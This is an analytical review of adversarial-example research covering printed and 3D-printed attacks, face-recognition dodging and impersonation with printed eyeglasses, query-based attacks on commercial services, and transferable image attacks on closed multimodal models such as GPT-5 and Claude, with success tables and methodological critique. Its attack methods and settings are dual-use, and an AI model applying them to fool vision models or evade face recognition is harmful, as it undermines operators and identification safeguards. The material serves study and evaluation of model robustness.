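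The destruction rate counts an adversarial example as destroyed only if the network gives its photo the correct label. If an attacker prints a picture of a beagle that the network classifies as a fire engine, and the network labels the photo of the print "tractor", the example still counts as having survived. The least-likely label therefore survived on at most 27.8 per cent of the pictures counted at ε = 16, and perhaps on far fewer.

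### Confident errors in front of a camera

For the second experiment, Kurakin and colleagues kept only pictures that the network labelled correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack, with a probability of at least 0.8 for the wrong label. High confidence did not consistently protect errors from the camera. Compared with the first experiment, the destruction rate fell for the one-step attack but rose for both iterative attacks. The same happened at the three smaller budgets.

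Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations", combinations of small pixel changes that work only together. Printing and photographing an image alters the exact pixel values and breaks the combination. The one-step attack makes a cruder change, so small disturbances affect it less.

The filter may also have selected different kinds of picture for different attacks. At ε = 16, the network recognised 82 per cent of the photos of clean versions for the one-step attack, but 93 and 96 per cent for the iterative ones. The one-step attack probably produced confident errors mainly on pictures that were already hard for the network to recognise, and such pictures are less likely to return to the correct label. The filter also required the correct label to be outside the top five, so it didn't select for confidence alone. High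 confidence on a digital file clearly doesn't guarantee that an error will persist when the picture is printed and photographed. To find out whether higher confidence makes errors less likely to persist, an experimenter would have to print the same pictures at several values of κ.

### Planning for many views

Kurakin and colleagues made no attempt to prepare their examples for printing. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did, and the chosen label then survived most of the time. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for one altered picture or object that works on average over many views. If T is a random transformation, such as a rotation with a change of lighting, the attack maximises the average over T of

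log p_t(T(x′)) − λ · d(T(x′), T(x)),

where p_t is the probability of the target label and d is a colour distance that roughly matches what people see. The constant λ sets how strongly the attack avoids visible changes. At each step the attack samples some transformations, computes the gradient through each and moves in the average direction. For a solid object, the transformation includes drawing it from a random angle, and the attack alters the colours on its surface. A combination of pixel changes that works from only one angle adds little to this average.

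Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3, the network that Kurakin and colleagues had used, and chose every target label at random. They distinguished the target label from other wrong labels, which the destruction rate does not do.

| Test | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat pictures, simulated views | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 200 solid objects, simulated views | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
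| 3D-printed turtle, target "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| 3D-printed baseball, target "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The last two rows each come from 100 photos taken from many angles. An attacker who accepted any wrong label would have succeeded on 98 per cent of the turtle photos and 90 per cent of the baseball photos, compared with 82 and 59 per cent for the chosen label. Both sets of figures come from the same two objects, so differences between samples can't explain the gap. Many of the photos that missed the chosen label received a related one. The turtle's most common labels after "rifle" were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery".

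An attack that must work across a wider range of views generally has to make larger changes. Athalye and colleagues report that some of their examples are visibly altered, though people can still tell what the object is. They also did not limit the changes to 16 grey levels, so the contrast with the photo experiment reflects larger changes in some cases as well as better planning. Two printed objects are too few to estimate how often a random target would work on other objects.

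### Dodging and impersonation

Face recognition researchers compare the two goals more often, because each has an obvious use. They call the untargeted attack "dodging" and the targeted one "impersonation".

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, used printed eyeglass frames to test both dodging (any wrong label) and impersonation (a chosen label) against face-recognition networks to which they had full access. The frames cost about 22 cents each to print. To make them work on a moving face, the researchers optimised one colour pattern over a set of photos of the wearer, penalised abrupt colour changes that a camera might not capture, and avoided colours that their printer could not reproduce. Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without outside windows. One network was trained to recognise ten people and the other 143, and the researchers chose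 the impersonation targets at random.

| Network and wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people, first wearer | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people, second wearer | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people, third wearer | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people, first wearer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people, second wearer | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people, third wearer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

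Averaged over the six tests, dodging succeeded on 96 per cent of photos and impersonation on 68 per cent. Impersonation worked about one time in six for two of the targets and almost always for the others. In digital tests with the same frames, both goals had succeeded every time on these two networks, so digital tests alone would have missed the difference.

The third wearer had trouble even with dodging on the smaller network. He was the only one of the three who wore glasses in the training photos, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. Normal-sized frames never fooled the network, and the figures in the table come from larger ones.

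The last column shows the effect of requiring a confident answer. The operator of a real system may accept a name only if its probability exceeds a threshold. Sharif and colleagues set the threshold at 0.85 for the smaller network, which stopped all accidental false matches and still accepted 92 per cent of genuine ones. An impersonator must then make the target at least 5.7 times as probable as everyone else combined, a margin of at least 1.7 logits. The threshold lowered the average impersonation rate from 68 to 54 per cent. It does not hinder someone who only wants to avoid recognition, because an answer below the threshold doesn't name them either.

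Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, reported improved glasses for both dodging and impersonation. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) compared their method with a new one, FaceAdv, using ten attackers and three targets. The earlier method achieved impersonation on image files but not in front of a camera. FaceAdv worked in both settings, though its impersonation rate fell by 50 per cent on average from files to physical tests. The paper also found impersonation harder than dodging.

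An attacker can sometimes impersonate someone else without dodging recognition as themselves. A classifier that outputs a single name would give the face only one identity, but many face systems compare two pictures and accept them as the same person if they are similar enough, so one altered face can match both the target and the attacker. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) found that most examples that achieved impersonation on an unseen model failed to dodge it. An attacker who could face legal consequences needs both results, so the paper's method adds the two goals together in one loss and tries to reduce the conflict between them.

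More recent attacks use other disguises. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, describes adversarial medical bandages that work for both goals and patterned face masks for impersonation. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) mentions 3D-printed face coverings and patterns projected onto the face, but notes that such attacks often require special equipment or must be designed for one person.

### Digit models on Amazon and Google

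The best-known success rates against commercial services come from an untargeted attack on handwritten digits. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) made Amazon's service mislabel 96.19 per cent of altered digits and Google's 88.94 per cent. They uploaded the MNIST training digits to services that train a model automatically, then attacked the resulting models rather than products the companies had built for customers. The attack used no knowledge of how the models worked.

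The attack needed 800 queries per service. Papernot and colleagues first asked the service to label 100 digits. They trained their own simple model on those labels, generated new digits where that model's output changed quickly, and asked the service to label those too. After three rounds, they applied the fast gradient sign method to their own model, with an L∞ budget of 0.3 of the range from black to white, and sent the service 10,000 altered digits.

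Both services were easy to attack. Their models were only about 92 per cent accurate on unaltered digits, so they misclassified about 8 per cent before any attack. According to Amazon's documentation, its service used logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers, and the attackers' own model happened to be of the same type. When the attackers used a neural network instead, with the same number of queries, the misclassification rates were 87.44 per cent for Amazon and 84.50 per cent for Google. Papernot and colleagues did not test whether they could make the services output a particular wrong digit.

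Sharif and colleagues tried to get chosen answers from a commercial face recognition service, Face++. They trained it on ten people and drew coloured glasses onto photo files. For dodging, randomly coloured glasses worked immediately on several pictures. For impersonation, they used a search that repeatedly adjusts 25 candidate designs, guided by the three names and scores that Face++ returned. If the target was not among the three names, the search first aimed at someone who was. The search succeeded for all four pairs of attacker and target in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. Tests on ImageNet took thousands of queries, but here there were only ten possible names and no limit on how much the glasses could change.

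### Targets without labels

Multimodal language models such as GPT-5 and Claude describe pictures in sentences, so an attacker has no list of labels to choose from. Most researchers define the target with a second picture. If the attacker alters a picture of a beagle and the target picture shows a fire engine, the attack succeeds when the model describes the altered picture much as it would describe the fire engine.

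These models are closed, so the attacker works on open image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) alter a picture so that its features on three such encoders resemble those of a target picture, then send it to the victim model. They change each pixel value by at most 16/255 and run the attack for up to 300 steps. The victim model describes both the altered picture and the target, and another language model, GPT-4o, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counts as a success.

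Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, used the same budget and cut-off for both goals. Their untargeted attack succeeds if the description of the altered picture scores below 0.5 for similarity to the description of the original. The table gives the rates for their attack, MPCAttack. For Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with captions written by people, they used those captions as the standard of comparison instead of the victim model's descriptions.

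| Victim | ImageNet: any wrong description, target description | Flickr30K: any wrong description, target description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7%, 78.4% | 61.8%, 23.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.2%, 88.0% | 54.5%, 24.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 66.7%, 8.2% | 65.2%, 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 97.6%, 78.9% | 38.0%, 12.9% |

The target description was harder to get on every model, though on GPT-5 the gap was only 11 points for ImageNet pictures. The size of the gap means little, because one criterion is easier to meet by accident than the other. CoA, one of the weakest attacks in the comparison, got the target description from Claude 3.5 for 0.1 per cent of ImageNet pictures, so accidental successes are rare for that goal. But its untargeted success rate was 36.1 per cent on Claude 3.5 and only 5.1 per cent on GPT-5. Claude may describe a nearly unchanged picture in different words each time. If so, much of the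 66.7 per cent in the table may not be due to MPCAttack. Running unaltered pictures through the same test would show whether this is happening.

The standard of comparison also matters. The targeted rate, averaged over the four models, fell from 63 per cent on ImageNet to 19 per cent on Flickr30K. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's single description may not cover all the perspectives in the five captions for each Flickr30K photo. The photographs also differ between the two datasets, so the captions may not account for the whole drop.

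The same attack on the same model gets very different scores in different papers. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack and reported 95 per cent success on GPT-4o and 29 per cent on Claude 3.5. In a comparison in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), M-Attack scored 73 and 10 per cent on the same two models. Li and colleagues measured 57.6 and 3.5 per cent on ImageNet pictures.

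Some papers also apply a stricter test based on keywords. People assign three keywords to each target picture, and the researchers count how many appear in the victim model's answer. For M-Attack on GPT-4o, 82 per cent of answers contained at least one keyword, 54 per cent at least two and 13 per cent all three. A judged success rate of 95 per cent therefore includes many answers that described only part of the target.

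These rates are not comparable with those for class labels. An attack that aims for "fire engine" on an ImageNet classifier succeeds only if that label gets the highest score of 1,000, so "tow truck" counts as a failure. A judge might accept "a red truck on a street" as close enough to a picture of a fire engine, and the experimenter decides how close is enough. The Clarifai test also required researchers to judge whether an answer was close to the target. L2T's 83 per cent success rate at making convolutional networks give a chosen label therefore meets a different standard for success from MPCAttack's 88 per cent on GPT-5.

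These attacks also work on newer models. Yuan and colleagues tested 15 models from seven developers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They report that their method beat the strongest earlier one on every closed model, with a gain of 12.3 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) computes one perturbation per target and adds it to any picture, instead of computing a new one for each picture. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 85.5 per cent of the pictures used to compute the perturbation and on 61.7 per cent of new ones.

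None of these studies measures how confident the victim model is in its wrong description. The paper on M-Attack claims that the attack makes models "more confident and detailed" about the target, but its evidence is keyword matches, which measure only detail. A model can list every feature of a fire engine while giving that description only slightly more probability than another. The similarity score doesn't measure this margin either, because it compares the wording of two answers, not their probabilities.
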